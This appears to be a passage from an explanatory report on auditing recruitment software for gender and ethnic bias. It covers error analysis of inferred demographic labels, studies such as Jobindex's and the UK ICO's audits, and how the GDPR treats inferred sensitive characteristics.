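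A language model may internally represent an applicant's gender when it processes their name, but still give the CV the same score if the name is changed. Similarly, a recruiter may know which applicants are women but rank everyone by typing speed. Neither discriminates directly, though the typing test could still produce unequal results for men and women.

It is hard to establish that the system ignores gender. The models Karvonen and Marks tested seemed to ignore it with simple prompts but not with realistic ones. An employer therefore has to test the system with its own prompts and adverts, and repeat the test when either changes. Another option is to edit the model's internal representation of gender, which would make the result depend less on the prompt.

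### When results differ but nobody's group is recoverable

When selection rates differ between groups, the decision itself is always a weak proxy for group membership. In the original pool, the employer selected 50% of group A and 35% of group B. Group B makes up 20% of all applicants, but 15% of those selected (70 of 470) and 25% of those rejected (130 of 530). If the employer based its decisions entirely on the application materials, those materials must contain some information about group membership, unless the gap is due to chance.

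That information can be far too weak to identify anyone. Someone who knew only which applicants were selected would still do best to guess that every applicant belonged to group A. Using rejection as a sign of belonging to group B gives an AUC of 0.575, barely better than chance, yet the four-fifths rule flags this pool.

The pymetrics games could be an example, since they contain no names or obvious signs of race. Bommasani and colleagues didn't report how well a classifier could predict race from the way people played. Even that result wouldn't settle whether there was indirect discrimination, which depends on the selection method's effect and justification.

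### When a correct guess widens the shortlist

Suppose an employer correctly infers applicants' groups and notices that few members of group B have reached the shortlist. It then invites the 20 highest-scoring rejected applicants from group B to interview. Even if nobody else loses an interview, the decision depends on group, because a rejected applicant from group A with the same score gets no invitation. If the number of interviews is fixed, 20 other applicants also lose their places.

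Even if the employer means well, the decision about who gets an interview still depends on applicants' group. The employer's intentions may affect whether this is legal, and the rules differ between countries. Lowering the pass mark for everyone would also bring in more members of group B, without using anyone's group to decide who gets an interview.

### What accuracy does and doesn't measure

The accuracy of a guess shows how much an application reveals, and therefore how precisely a system could target a group, but not whether the system uses the guess or how many people lose out as a result.

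Suppose that half of each group in the invented pool would normally be selected, but the system rejects everyone it labels as B. It labels 200 people this way, either fairly accurately, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, or at random:

| How the system guesses | Group A members who lose a place | Group B members who lose a place | Selection rates (A, B) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
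| Fairly accurately | 20 | 80 | 47.5%, 10% | 0.21 |
| At random | 80 | 20 | 40%, 40% | 1.00 |

In both cases, 100 people lose a place because the system labels them as B. If its guesses are accurate, most of these people belong to group B, and selection rates differ widely between the groups. If its guesses are random, the gap disappears, and a bias audit based on applicants' true groups would not detect a problem.

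In practice, classification errors are rarely random. The name-based software misclassified the gender of 43% of Chinese women, so any penalty intended for men would also affect many of them. A woman rejected because the software classified her as male loses an interview, just as a correctly classified man would.

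## Measuring group differences with inferred labels

A bias audit compares the selection rates of whole groups, so it can still be accurate when some individuals are mislabelled. If a classifier swaps the labels of two selected applicants, one from group A and one from group B, both rates stay correct. Errors seldom cancel out exactly, and their effect depends on whether the mislabelled applicants were more or less likely to be selected than the rest of their group.

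### When errors are unrelated to selection

In the invented pool, the employer selected 400 of group A's 800 members (50%) and 70 of group B's 200 (35%), a selection-rate ratio of 0.70. Suppose an auditor doesn't know the applicants' groups and uses a classifier that correctly labels 90% of group A and 60% of group B, for an overall accuracy of 84%. Suppose also that, within each group, the classifier mislabels selected and rejected applicants at the same rate.

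| Label | From group A | From group B | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 (360 selected) | 80 (28 selected) | 388 of 800 | 48.5% |
| B | 80 (40 selected) | 120 (42 selected) | 82 of 200 | 41% |

The measured ratio is 41% ÷ 48.5% = 0.85, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio fails it. The totals don't reveal the error either, because the classifier labels 200 people as B, the correct number.

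The gap shrinks because each label covers a mixture of the two groups. Let *p* be the share of people labelled B who really belong to group B, and *q* the share of people labelled A who do. The selection rates are then:

- labelled B: p × 35% + (1 − p) × 50% = 50% − p × 15 points
- labelled A: q × 35% + (1 − q) × 50% = 50% − q × 15 points

The difference between them is (p − q) × 15 points. The same steps work for any pair of selection rates, so whenever errors are unrelated to selection within each group:

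measured gap = true gap × [P(B | labelled B) − P(B | labelled A)]

Here p is 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6 and q is 80 ÷ 800 = 0.1. The factor of 0.5 reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to 7.5.

The factor is positive for any classifier that does better than chance, so errors of this kind can shrink a gap but not reverse it. If an audit with such labels finds a clear gap, the true one is probably larger. An audit that finds no clear gap is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the errors shrink the gap and a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from luck. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap of 7.5 points would arise in about 6% of pools this size, narrowly missing the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

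Labeling errors distort the measured ratio most when a group is small, because a larger share of the "B" labels is then wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants belonged to group B, the factor would fall to 0.10 and the measured ratio would rise to 0.97.

An auditor who knows p and q can reverse the calculation to get 7.5 ÷ 0.5 = 15 points. This works only if p and q are right for this pool and the errors are unrelated to selection.

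### When errors depend on selection

Now suppose the classifier labels everyone in group A correctly but mistakes 80 members of group B for members of A, perhaps because their names are common in group A. The employer selected 40 of these 80 people (50%) and 30 of the other 120 (25%), which still makes 70 in total.

The selection rate is now 50% for people labelled A (440 of 880) and 25% for those labelled B (30 of 120). The measured ratio is 0.50, so the audit overstates the gap. This classifier is 92% accurate and all its "B" labels are right, but its measured gap of 25 points is further from the true gap than the 7.5 points measured with the 84% accurate classifier.

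Discrimination by name could easily produce this pattern. A recruiter who rejects people with recognisably group B names rejects the same people the classifier recognises. The audit then gives the right selection rate for those 120 people but the wrong one for group B as a whole. Résumé whitening would have a similar effect, since a changed first name can both improve an applicant's chances and mislead the classifier.

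Errors can also hide the gap completely. If the employer had selected 10 of the 80 mislabelled people and 60 of the other 120, the rate would be 46.6% for people labelled A and 50% for those labelled B, so group B would appear to have a slight advantage. This could happen if the classifier mostly missed applicants from poorer families who also had weaker qualifications. Lockhart and colleagues found that name-based tools recognised Black authors more often if a parent had a PhD, which fits part of this pattern.

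### Probabilities instead of labels

Methods such as BISG, which combines surname and place, produce a probability for each group. Turning a 73% probability into the label "B" discards the other 27%. An auditor can instead count that applicant as 0.73 of a member of group B and 0.27 of a member of group A:

group B's selection rate = sum of the selected applicants' B probabilities ÷ sum of all applicants' B probabilities

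In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) compared this weighted estimate with the usual method, which labels people whose probability exceeds a cut-off and leaves out the rest. They studied lending, where applicants' race is often unknown because US lenders generally can't require people applying for car loans or credit cards to state it.

One example from Chen and colleagues has two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The rich one contains 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poor one has the reverse. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority in their neighbourhood gets 30% of the labels wrong. The table shows the gap in approval rates under three lending policies. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is a variation.

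| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area and no one in the poor area | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: approve 70% of A and 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A and 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Rich area: approve 80% of A and 70% of B. Poor area: 30% of A and 20% of B | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

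Using labels exaggerates the gap under all three policies, because it substitutes the difference between the neighbourhoods for the difference between the groups. Using probabilities gives the exact gap under the first policy, where neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

The weighted estimate assumes that, among people with the same proxies, group makes no difference to the outcome. This is awkward for an audit, because unequal treatment of otherwise similar people is one of the things the auditor is looking for. If an employer prefers members of group A to members of group B with the same surname and address, the weighted estimate will understate the gap.

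The assumption holds automatically if the screening system always gives the same score to the same inputs and the auditor estimates group membership from *all* those inputs. The system can't distinguish between two applicants whose inputs are identical, so the weighted estimate is unbiased. BISG doesn't meet this condition for software that reads whole CVs, because it uses far less information than the software does.

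The probabilities must also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 73% of the applicants given a 73% probability of belonging to group B do belong to it. Census figures may not give calibrated probabilities, because they describe all the residents of a district, and those who apply for a job in finance may be a very different mix.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from neighbourhood alone because the data had no surnames. Labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while probabilities understated them. Most people lived in areas where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the table's third policy.

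Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of people without a label from 6.5% to 63% and tended to make the overstatement worse. An auditor without the true answers would have no way to choose the best cut-off.

Such errors can be expensive. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on BISG in its case against the car lender Ally, which settled for $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because other researchers found that the method tended to overstate disparities.

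### The limits of proxies

More applicants would reduce the role of luck but wouldn't solve this problem. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that proxies generally can't determine the gap, however much data an auditor has. The auditor has one dataset that links proxies to decisions and another that links proxies to groups, but none that links groups to decisions.

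The first classifier in this section labels 200 people as B. The auditor may know that 120 of them belong to group B and that the employer selected 82 of the 200. The number of group B members among those 82 could still be anywhere from 2 to 82, since only 80 people with this label come from group A. The employer could also have selected all or none of the 80 group B members labelled A.

The employer could have selected from 2 to 162 of group B's 200 members. The true figure is 70, but the data are equally consistent with a gap in selection rates of 57.5 percentage points in favour of group A and one of 42.5 points in favour of group B. Any single estimate within that range depends on an assumption about how the labelling errors relate to selection.

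Kallus and colleagues worked out how to calculate the narrowest range for the gap between groups that the data allow. They tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and included zero, so the data couldn't establish which group had the advantage. Using surnames might have narrowed the ranges.

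Better proxies narrow the range of possible gaps, and a proxy that perfectly predicts either the group or the decision reduces it to a single value. Gender is therefore much easier to audit than ethnicity in countries where first names reliably indicate gender. Suppose 500 people have women's names and 500 have men's, and the labels are right for 99% of each set. If the employer selects 40% of the first set and 50% of the second, the true gap must be between 8 and 12 points, whichever people the classifier got wrong.

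### Adding a small self-reported sample

If some applicants have stated their group, the auditor can check how errors in the inferred labels relate to selection. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses a small sample of this kind to bound the gap for everybody else.

Their method calculates two estimates from the whole pool. One is the weighted estimate. The other uses linear regression to find how the selection rate changes with the probability of belonging to group B, then extends that line from 0% to 100%. For the first classifier, people labelled A have a 10% probability of belonging to group B and people labelled B have a 60% probability. The selection rate falls by 7.5 points between them, so it would fall by 15 points over the full range. With only two probabilities, this is the same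 as dividing the measured gap by 0.5, the difference between the probabilities.

The table applies each method to the section's two main examples, in which the true gap is always 15 points.

| Method | Errors unrelated to selection | Errors related to selection |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 7.5 points | 25 points |
| Probabilities (weighted) | 3.75 points | 15 points |
| Regression | 15 points | 27.5 points |

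The weighted estimate and the regression are each exactly right in one example and badly wrong in the other. Switching from labels to probabilities makes the result worse in the first example. An auditor who saw only the labels and selection rates couldn't tell which method to trust.

However, the true gap always lies between the weighted and regression estimates if two patterns point in the same direction on average:

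- Among applicants with the same estimated probability, actual members of group B have a lower selection rate than members of group A.
- Within each actual group, applicants with a higher estimated probability of belonging to group B have a lower selection rate.

The auditor can check both patterns in the self-reported sample, which contains each person's group, probability and outcome. If the patterns run in opposite directions, the true group difference may not lie between the two estimates.

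Elzayn and colleagues tested this on voter records from six US states that record race. They trained models to predict who would vote, then measured the gap between Black and other voters in the predictions and in two kinds of error rate. Each test covered 150,000 people, but the method used the recorded race of a sample of only 1,500. The ranges it produced always contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and nearly always showed its direction. On average, they were 3.8 times narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues, which doesn't use the sample.

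Few employers could match those conditions. The 1,500 people were a random sample, whereas applicants choose whether to answer a monitoring form, and selective non-response can distort the patterns the auditor needs to check. Most vacancies also attract far fewer applicants. If 100 random members of the invented pool stated their group, only about 20 would be labelled B. The auditor's estimate of the correction factor could then easily be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72, which would put the corrected gap between 10 and 27 points. That range doesn't account for chance in who got selected.

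### Comparing recruiters and software at Jobindex

The Danish job portal Jobindex shows how an audit can come to depend on inferred labels. In September 2021 it stopped asking new users for their gender and age, because it didn't want recruiters to take them into account, and removed names and photos from recruiters' search results. When Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers later wanted to measure gender bias on the site, they used self-reported gender where they had it. For another 36% of the CVs, they inferred gender from names, using their table of about 600,000 name–gender pairs. The remaining 23% had no label.

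Jobindex's recruiters find and contact an average of about 23 suitable candidates per vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommendations, which they may use or skip before searching the database themselves. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each method, it divides the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had equal chances of being contacted.

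| Way of working | Vacancies | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter skips the recommendations and searches | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Software alone (hypothetical) | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiter reviews the recommendations, then searches | 37,070 | 0.85 |

To assess the software alone, Kaya and Bogers assumed that Jobindex would contact as many candidates as the recruiter did, starting from the top of the list. They suggest that the software may have learned its preference for men from decisions recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

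Recruiters who reviewed the list partly corrected it. The candidates they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they later found in their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. The ratio was 0.81 for candidates found by recruiters who skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together are fairer than either alone, and that seeing the recommendations somehow improves the later searches.

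The evidence that software alone is less balanced than recruiters is fairly strong, because the difference is large and the study covers many vacancies. The benefit of combining the two is less certain. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked, so the vacancies where they used them may have differed from the others from the start. The software's lists suggest that they did. The ratio at the top of the list was 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the recommendations and 0.70 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for those where they didn't. This difference of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter acted, and it is most of the 0.04 difference between the combined approach and searching alone.

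The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, without adjusting for their qualifications or the jobs they wanted. Men had the higher contact rate in 74 of the 87 job categories, so differences between occupations don't explain the whole gap. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 even in childcare, where most candidates are women, but 2.43 for medical secretaries.

Label errors are probably a minor problem here. If the name table is right for 99% of people, random errors would move a true ratio of 0.81 by less than 0.01. Kaya and Bogers also repeated the analysis using only self-reported gender and found the same trends, with slightly different values. But this check covers only people who registered before September 2021, and neither analysis includes candidates without a label. Some of these candidates have names that aren't in the table, probably including many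 foreign names. If recruiters treated foreign women differently from Danish women, the study could miss much of the difference.

The study doesn't cover job offers, because Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired. It does record candidates' replies, and more balanced lists did not receive fewer positive replies.

### The dispute over inferred data

The ICO's 2024 report on recruitment software concluded that "inferred or estimated data will not be adequate and accurate enough" for monitoring bias. The auditors found that providers could infer only gender, ethnicity and age, and ethnicity only in broad categories such as "Asian". The providers generally couldn't show that their estimates were reliable enough, and very few had properly assessed the risk that a bias test based on those estimates would miss real bias.

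The worked example supports that concern. Under the four-fifths rule, which many of the providers used, a classifier that was right for 84% of applicants turned a failing ratio of 0.70 into a passing 0.85. Inferred labels can also enable discrimination. One company in the ICO's report inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their profiles, then let recruiters filter candidates by the results.

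The ICO recommends giving candidates an optional survey after the recruitment process instead of inferring their characteristics. New York City's rule on bias audits also doesn't accept inferred data. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported race in their study of pymetrics.

Some companies defend making estimates for groups, as long as they don't label individuals. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), Osoba, He and colleagues at LinkedIn describe how the company uses BISG probabilities to check its ranking software for racial differences in the US. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race, and they may differ from the rest. LinkedIn first tried to correct the self-reported sample for this. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias but did not reliably show its size, and each AI system would have needed its own correction.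 The company now calculates probabilities when it needs them, encrypts them and deletes them after adding up the results.

Other platforms have similar systems. Osoba and colleagues report that Airbnb uses an outside organisation's estimates to compare how often hosts accept guests of different races. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that Meta uses BISG to measure who sees its adverts. To settle a lawsuit by the US housing department, Meta had agreed to build a system for measuring and reducing racial disparities in advertising.

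The companies mainly argue that without estimates they would have no usable figures on race, so serious bias could go unnoticed. Avoiding individual labels also makes misuse harder, because there is no list of members' races for a recruiter to filter, but it doesn't make the figures accurate. LinkedIn uses the weighted estimate, which will tend to understate a gap if members of a minority do worse than other people with the same surname and postcode. BISG also assumes that surname and location are independent within each group. Osoba and colleagues accept that this is probably untrue, and that they still need to calibrate the probabilities for LinkedIn's members.

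The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when few people answer, and less about the statistics. The ICO's objection is strongest for ethnicity, especially for small groups and for audits that report a pass. It is weaker for gender where first names indicate it reliably, as at Jobindex. The ICO's wording doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it presumably covers probabilities as well as labels.

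A survey after the decision has its own errors. In the invented pool, selective non-response raised the measured ratio to 1.04. The classifier's 0.85 was closer to the true 0.70, although both would have passed. An employer with both kinds of data can compare them, and a large disagreement would be a good reason not to rely on either.

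## Risks and legal status of stored characteristics

Storing a guess about an applicant's gender, ethnicity or age creates new risks for the applicant and brings the guess under data protection law. A recruiter who reads the name Maria and assumes the applicant is a woman may forget the guess by the next application, but software that makes the same guess can save it in the applicant's profile, where other recruiters may still find it years later.

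### Guesses, labels and stored text

A recruitment process can contain an applicant's gender, ethnicity or age in three forms:

| Form | Example | How a recruiter could search for it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing guess | A recruiter assumes that Maria is a woman | Not possible | Nothing to remove |
| Written label | Her profile contains "Gender: female (estimated)" | Filter by that field | Delete the field and every copy |
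| Implicit in other data | Her CV mentions a women's engineering society | Search for revealing words or run a classifier | Rewrite or delete the CV and anything derived from it |

Some search tools store an embedding of each CV, a list of numbers derived from the whole document, so that recruiters can find candidates with similar CVs. A classifier trained on enough examples could probably recover gender from the embedding, even though no single number stands for it, just as classifiers recovered gender from redacted résumés. Deleting the CV doesn't remove this risk if the system keeps the embedding.

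Software can make passing guesses too, as LinkedIn's does when it adds up its estimates of members' race and then deletes them.

Deleting saved labels makes misuse harder, although anyone with the CVs can infer the characteristics again at any time. Any recruiter can filter by a saved label, whereas creating new labels requires someone to decide to run a classifier, and that decision may leave evidence.

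### The risks of a written label

If an inferred characteristic is wrong and the employer saves it, the mistake is repeated every time the label is used. Suppose an employer considers 1,000 people for ten vacancies each, and a different recruiter guesses their gender each time, with an independent 10% chance of error. The recruiters would misclassify about 650 people at least once, but only about two of them more than four times. If software guessed once with the same error rate and saved the answer, it would misclassify about 100 people all ten times. The total number of errors is the same, but saving the label concentrates them on fewer people. The difference is smaller in practice, because recruiters who read the same name often make the same mistake.

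People can use a stored label for something its creator never intended. An analyst might estimate ethnicity for a bias audit and leave the results in a database that a developer later uses to train a screening system. If the employer has shared the database with other companies, correcting the original won't correct their copies.

An applicant can check her CV for mistakes, but she may not know that it has been given a label such as "Asian (estimated)", which nobody asked her to approve. If a recruiter uses that label to filter her out of a database search, she won't receive a rejection, because she never applied for that job.

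### The UK regulator's audits

The UK Information Commissioner's Office audited providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024 and found several creating records of inferred characteristics. Its auditors made 296 recommendations, and the providers accepted 97% in full and the rest in part.

Several providers predicted candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and added the results to the information they already held. They often had no valid legal basis for this. Candidates didn't always receive a clear explanation, and they couldn't access the new information. One provider inferred characteristics from names to monitor bias, but neither it nor the employers had properly told the candidates. Its privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the provider.

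The tool that let recruiters filter people by inferred gender and ethnicity searched a large database of profiles. The tool's provider had collected the profiles from job networking sites and data vendors, so many of the people profiled had probably never heard of the company. The ICO considered the filter unlikely to be fair or to have an appropriate legal basis.

A company that the ICO describes in the same terms, possibly the same one, promised to keep profiles for one year. But it restarted the year whenever it added new information, and so kept most of its database indefinitely. Several other providers openly planned to keep profiles forever. Most providers let the employer set the retention period, which was usually one or two years after the vacancy closed.

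When the ICO (2024) announced the results, it stated that it had confirmed that its recommendations were implemented. Its audit report is more cautious, stating that auditors followed up with certain companies that still posed significant risks and confirmed that these had "undertaken work towards" the changes. The audited providers had also agreed to take part, and the report doesn't give their number, so it can't show how common these practices are.

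The ICO prefers an optional survey, which also lets applicants know what the record contains and decline to answer.

### Breaches of applicant data

A breach of a recruitment database can expose applicants' personal characteristics. In 2018 PageUp, an Australian recruitment software company, discovered malware in its systems. It warned that an attacker might have accessed applicants' contact details and, in some cases, their gender, date of birth and nationality. PageUp later said it had found no specific evidence that anyone had taken the data.

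In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to a test account on McHire, a chatbot platform that McDonald's restaurants use to recruit staff, with "123456" as both the username and the password. A second flaw let them open other applicants' records by changing a number in a request. Judging by the numbering, there were about 64 million records. Those they opened contained names, contact details and chat transcripts. Paradox.ai, which runs the platform, fixed the flaws and said that the researchers had viewed only a handful of records and that nobody else had got in.

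Anyone who stole a list of names and addresses from either company could estimate ethnicity with BISG, which combines surname and place, even if the company had no field for ethnicity. Victims cannot change their ethnicity or date of birth after a theft, as they could a password.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies in the EU, and the UK kept a very similar law, the UK GDPR, when it left. Both regulate *personal data*, any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A written guess about an applicant is personal data even if it is wrong. A recruiter's unspoken assumption is not covered, because these laws apply to automated processing and organised files. Software that guesses an applicant's characteristics processes personal data even if it deletes the result immediately.

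Five of the GDPR's rules matter most for stored characteristics:

- *Lawful basis*: an organisation needs one of a short list of permitted grounds, such as consent, a legal obligation or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh.
- *Special category data*: for certain sensitive data, including data revealing ethnic origin, it also needs one of the conditions in Article 9.
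- *Purpose limitation*: it must collect data for a specific purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one.
- *Storage limitation*: it must not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.
- *Accuracy*: it must take reasonable steps to correct or delete data that is wrong.

The purpose limitation principle can prevent employers from reusing personal data, even with good intentions. Employers often ask new staff about their ethnicity for equality monitoring. The ICO accepts that these answers would be better than guesses for testing a recruitment tool for bias, but considers that reusing them this way is unlikely to comply with the principle.

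The ICO's *What is special category data?* lists ethnic origin as a special category, but not gender or age. An employer therefore needs a lawful basis to estimate applicants' gender, and both a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition to estimate their ethnicity. A record of someone's gender can still fall under Article 9 indirectly, for example if it reveals medical information about a change of gender. The ICO's audit report blurs the difference between gender and ethnicity by discussing predictions of both together and then calling the inferred information special category data.

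A company can often argue that it has a legitimate interest in checking its software for bias, but legitimate interest isn't an Article 9 condition. According to Lewis Silkin's *Special data in the HR context* (2024), the most likely conditions for UK employers are a legal obligation and the monitoring of equal opportunities, but the law firm expects both to apply only in very limited circumstances.

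### Whether every CV contains special category data

Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin. Nearly every CV contains a name, and a name can reveal ethnic origin, so nearly every CV seems to contain special category data. An employer would then need an Article 9 condition even to store one.

Treating names as data that reveal ethnicity would be very awkward for employers. The obvious condition for processing such data is the applicant's explicit consent, but consent has to be free, and someone who must agree in order to be considered for a job has little choice. That difficulty doesn't settle whether names reveal ethnicity, which depends on what "revealing" means. Software that used only surnames recognised nearly all the White voters in North Carolina but few of the Black voters. Many names therefore don't qualify if data must make a person's ethnicity nearly certain, but almost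 all do if any useful evidence is enough.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "special category data" broadly. CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, case C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, the law required people receiving public funds to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. The declarations didn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could infer it from the partner's name. In August 2022 the Court ruled that publishing such data was processing of special category data. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes its reasoning that the data could reveal sexual orientation "by means of an intellectual operation". The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, took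 the ruling to cover any personal data that could indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic.

This case can be distinguished from that of an ordinary CV. A partner's name usually gives a fairly definite answer, whereas a surname often gives only a probability. The Lithuanian authorities also published the declarations, while an applicant sends her CV to one employer.

Later rulings weaken both distinctions. The CJEU's *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned data that Meta collected from people's visits to other websites, and the ruling didn't depend on the data being published. According to the operative part, as given in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, Article 9 applies where processing "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed". The Court added that the company's aim doesn't matter. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online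 order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer may have bought it for someone else, so an inference that is only probable can be enough.

None of these cases was about CVs, and European regulators have sometimes read the law more narrowly. In their 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the EU's data protection authorities said that footage of a person in a wheelchair isn't automatically special category data, but becomes so when an organisation uses it to deduce something about the person's health. If the same approach applied to CVs, an employer could store a name without an Article 9 condition but would need one to run an ethnicity classifier. It is uncertain whether this approach is still valid after the Court's later rulings.

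#### The UK's test of intention

The UK regulator, the ICO, takes much the same approach. It asks whether an organisation intends to infer a sensitive characteristic, or to treat someone differently because of the inference. Simply holding names in a database doesn't meet this test. If the organisation does intend to make the inference, its confidence in the result doesn't matter, so a 55% guess that an applicant is Asian is treated the same as a 99% one.

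The certainty of an inference used to matter more. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* describes an earlier version, under which an inference counted as special category data if the organisation could make it with "a reasonable degree of certainty", but an educated guess did not. Even then, deliberate profiling counted. The ICO removed the reference to certainty in April 2024 and maintained that its underlying policy hadn't changed. According to its *Special category data* page, the ICO is reviewing the guidance after a new data law in 2025, so it may change again.

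The test is practical because it separates storing a CV from creating an ethnicity label, and creating the label adds most of the new risk. Its weakness is that a screening system may learn to give lower scores to applicants with certain names even though nobody intended it to consider ethnicity, and the company might then avoid Article 9 altogether. Discrimination law and the GDPR's general requirement of fairness would still protect the applicants, but the applicants would have to discover the problem first.

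EU employers can't rely on the British test. UK courts don't have to follow rulings the Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020, so the same CV could have a different legal status in Dublin than in Belfast.

#### Regulating use instead

Some scholars think the law should not start from a list of sensitive data. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Daniel Solove argues that modern inference makes the line between sensitive and ordinary data unworkable, because ordinary data can reveal almost anything. He thinks the law should regulate data according to the harm and risk of its use. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance by showing that the inference is relevant to the decision and the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result.

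Both proposals fit recruitment quite well. A filter that excludes women does as much harm as one that excludes an ethnic minority, but Article 9 covers only the ethnicity filter. A rule based on harm could treat both filters alike, and it wouldn't restrict an employer that only stored a CV.

Waiting for harmful use is a problem because applicants rarely see it. Someone whose profile never appears in a recruiter's search has no decision to complain about. A restriction on creating the label takes effect earlier, and a regulator can check whether a database has an ethnicity field without proving that anyone misused it. This is a good reason to keep a rule on deliberate inference even if the law also regulates harmful use. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal comes close to combining the two approaches, because the company must justify the inference before relying on it.

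### When the label is wrong

A false label also counts as special category data. The ICO's test doesn't depend on how certain the inference is, and in *Meta* the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. This makes sense for hiring, because a recruiter who avoids Pakistani applicants does the same harm to an Indian woman whose profile wrongly labels her Pakistani.

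An applicant who wants to correct an inferred label first has to find it. Under the GDPR, she can request a copy of her personal data, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. She may have to ask both the employer and the software provider. The *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for answering her request, while a *processor* only follows the controller's instructions. The ICO found that several providers wrongly described themselves as processors, and some tried to pass all their legal duties to employers.

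An applicant whose ethnicity has been inferred incorrectly can ask the controller to correct or delete the label. The employer might reply that "Pakistani, 70% probability" correctly records its estimate, and that could be true if 70% of people with her name are Pakistani. But a recruiter who filters by the label wrongly treats her as Pakistani.

In *Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that an authority must correct the gender recorded in a public register if the entry is inaccurate for the register's purpose. Hungary had recorded a transgender refugee as female in its asylum register and refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The Court held that the authority could ask for reasonable evidence, but not for proof of surgery. The right to correction also applies to private employers.

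An applicant who wants to correct an inferred ethnicity label has to reveal her actual ethnicity. She can avoid this by asking the employer to delete the label. In the UK she has a strong argument for deletion, because the ICO considers inferred data too inaccurate even for bias monitoring, which leaves the employer with few legitimate uses for the label.

A characteristic that is only implicit in a CV is harder to correct. If an embedding leads a search tool to group a man's CV with women's, he has no field to change. The provider could recalculate the embedding from an edited CV, but the man would have to know what caused the problem.

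### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should agree its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the institutions will then negotiate a final text. The existing rules apply until then. Any line of the proposal could still change (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

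The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't always count as personal just because somebody could identify the individual. This could have helped a company that held profiles without names. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected the change. A leaked early draft would also have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive characteristic, which would have removed most inferred ethnicity from the special categories. The Commission dropped that idea before publishing its proposal.

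#### Sensitive data in AI systems

The proposal does include a new Article 9 exception for AI. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, limits it to sensitive data that ends up in an AI system incidentally. For example, a company might train a screening model on old CVs, some of which mention volunteering at a mosque. The exception could apply if the company tried to filter out such details and removed any it later found. If removal would mean rebuilding the model, the company would instead have to prevent the system from using the details in its results.

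The exception wouldn't apply to a company that infers ethnicity on purpose, because the sensitive data is necessary for that purpose. The June draft also excludes sensitive data that people provide to a system in use, such as data in the CVs applicants upload. An ethnicity classifier would therefore need another Article 9 condition or an exception in a separate law, such as the AI Act's exception for bias testing.

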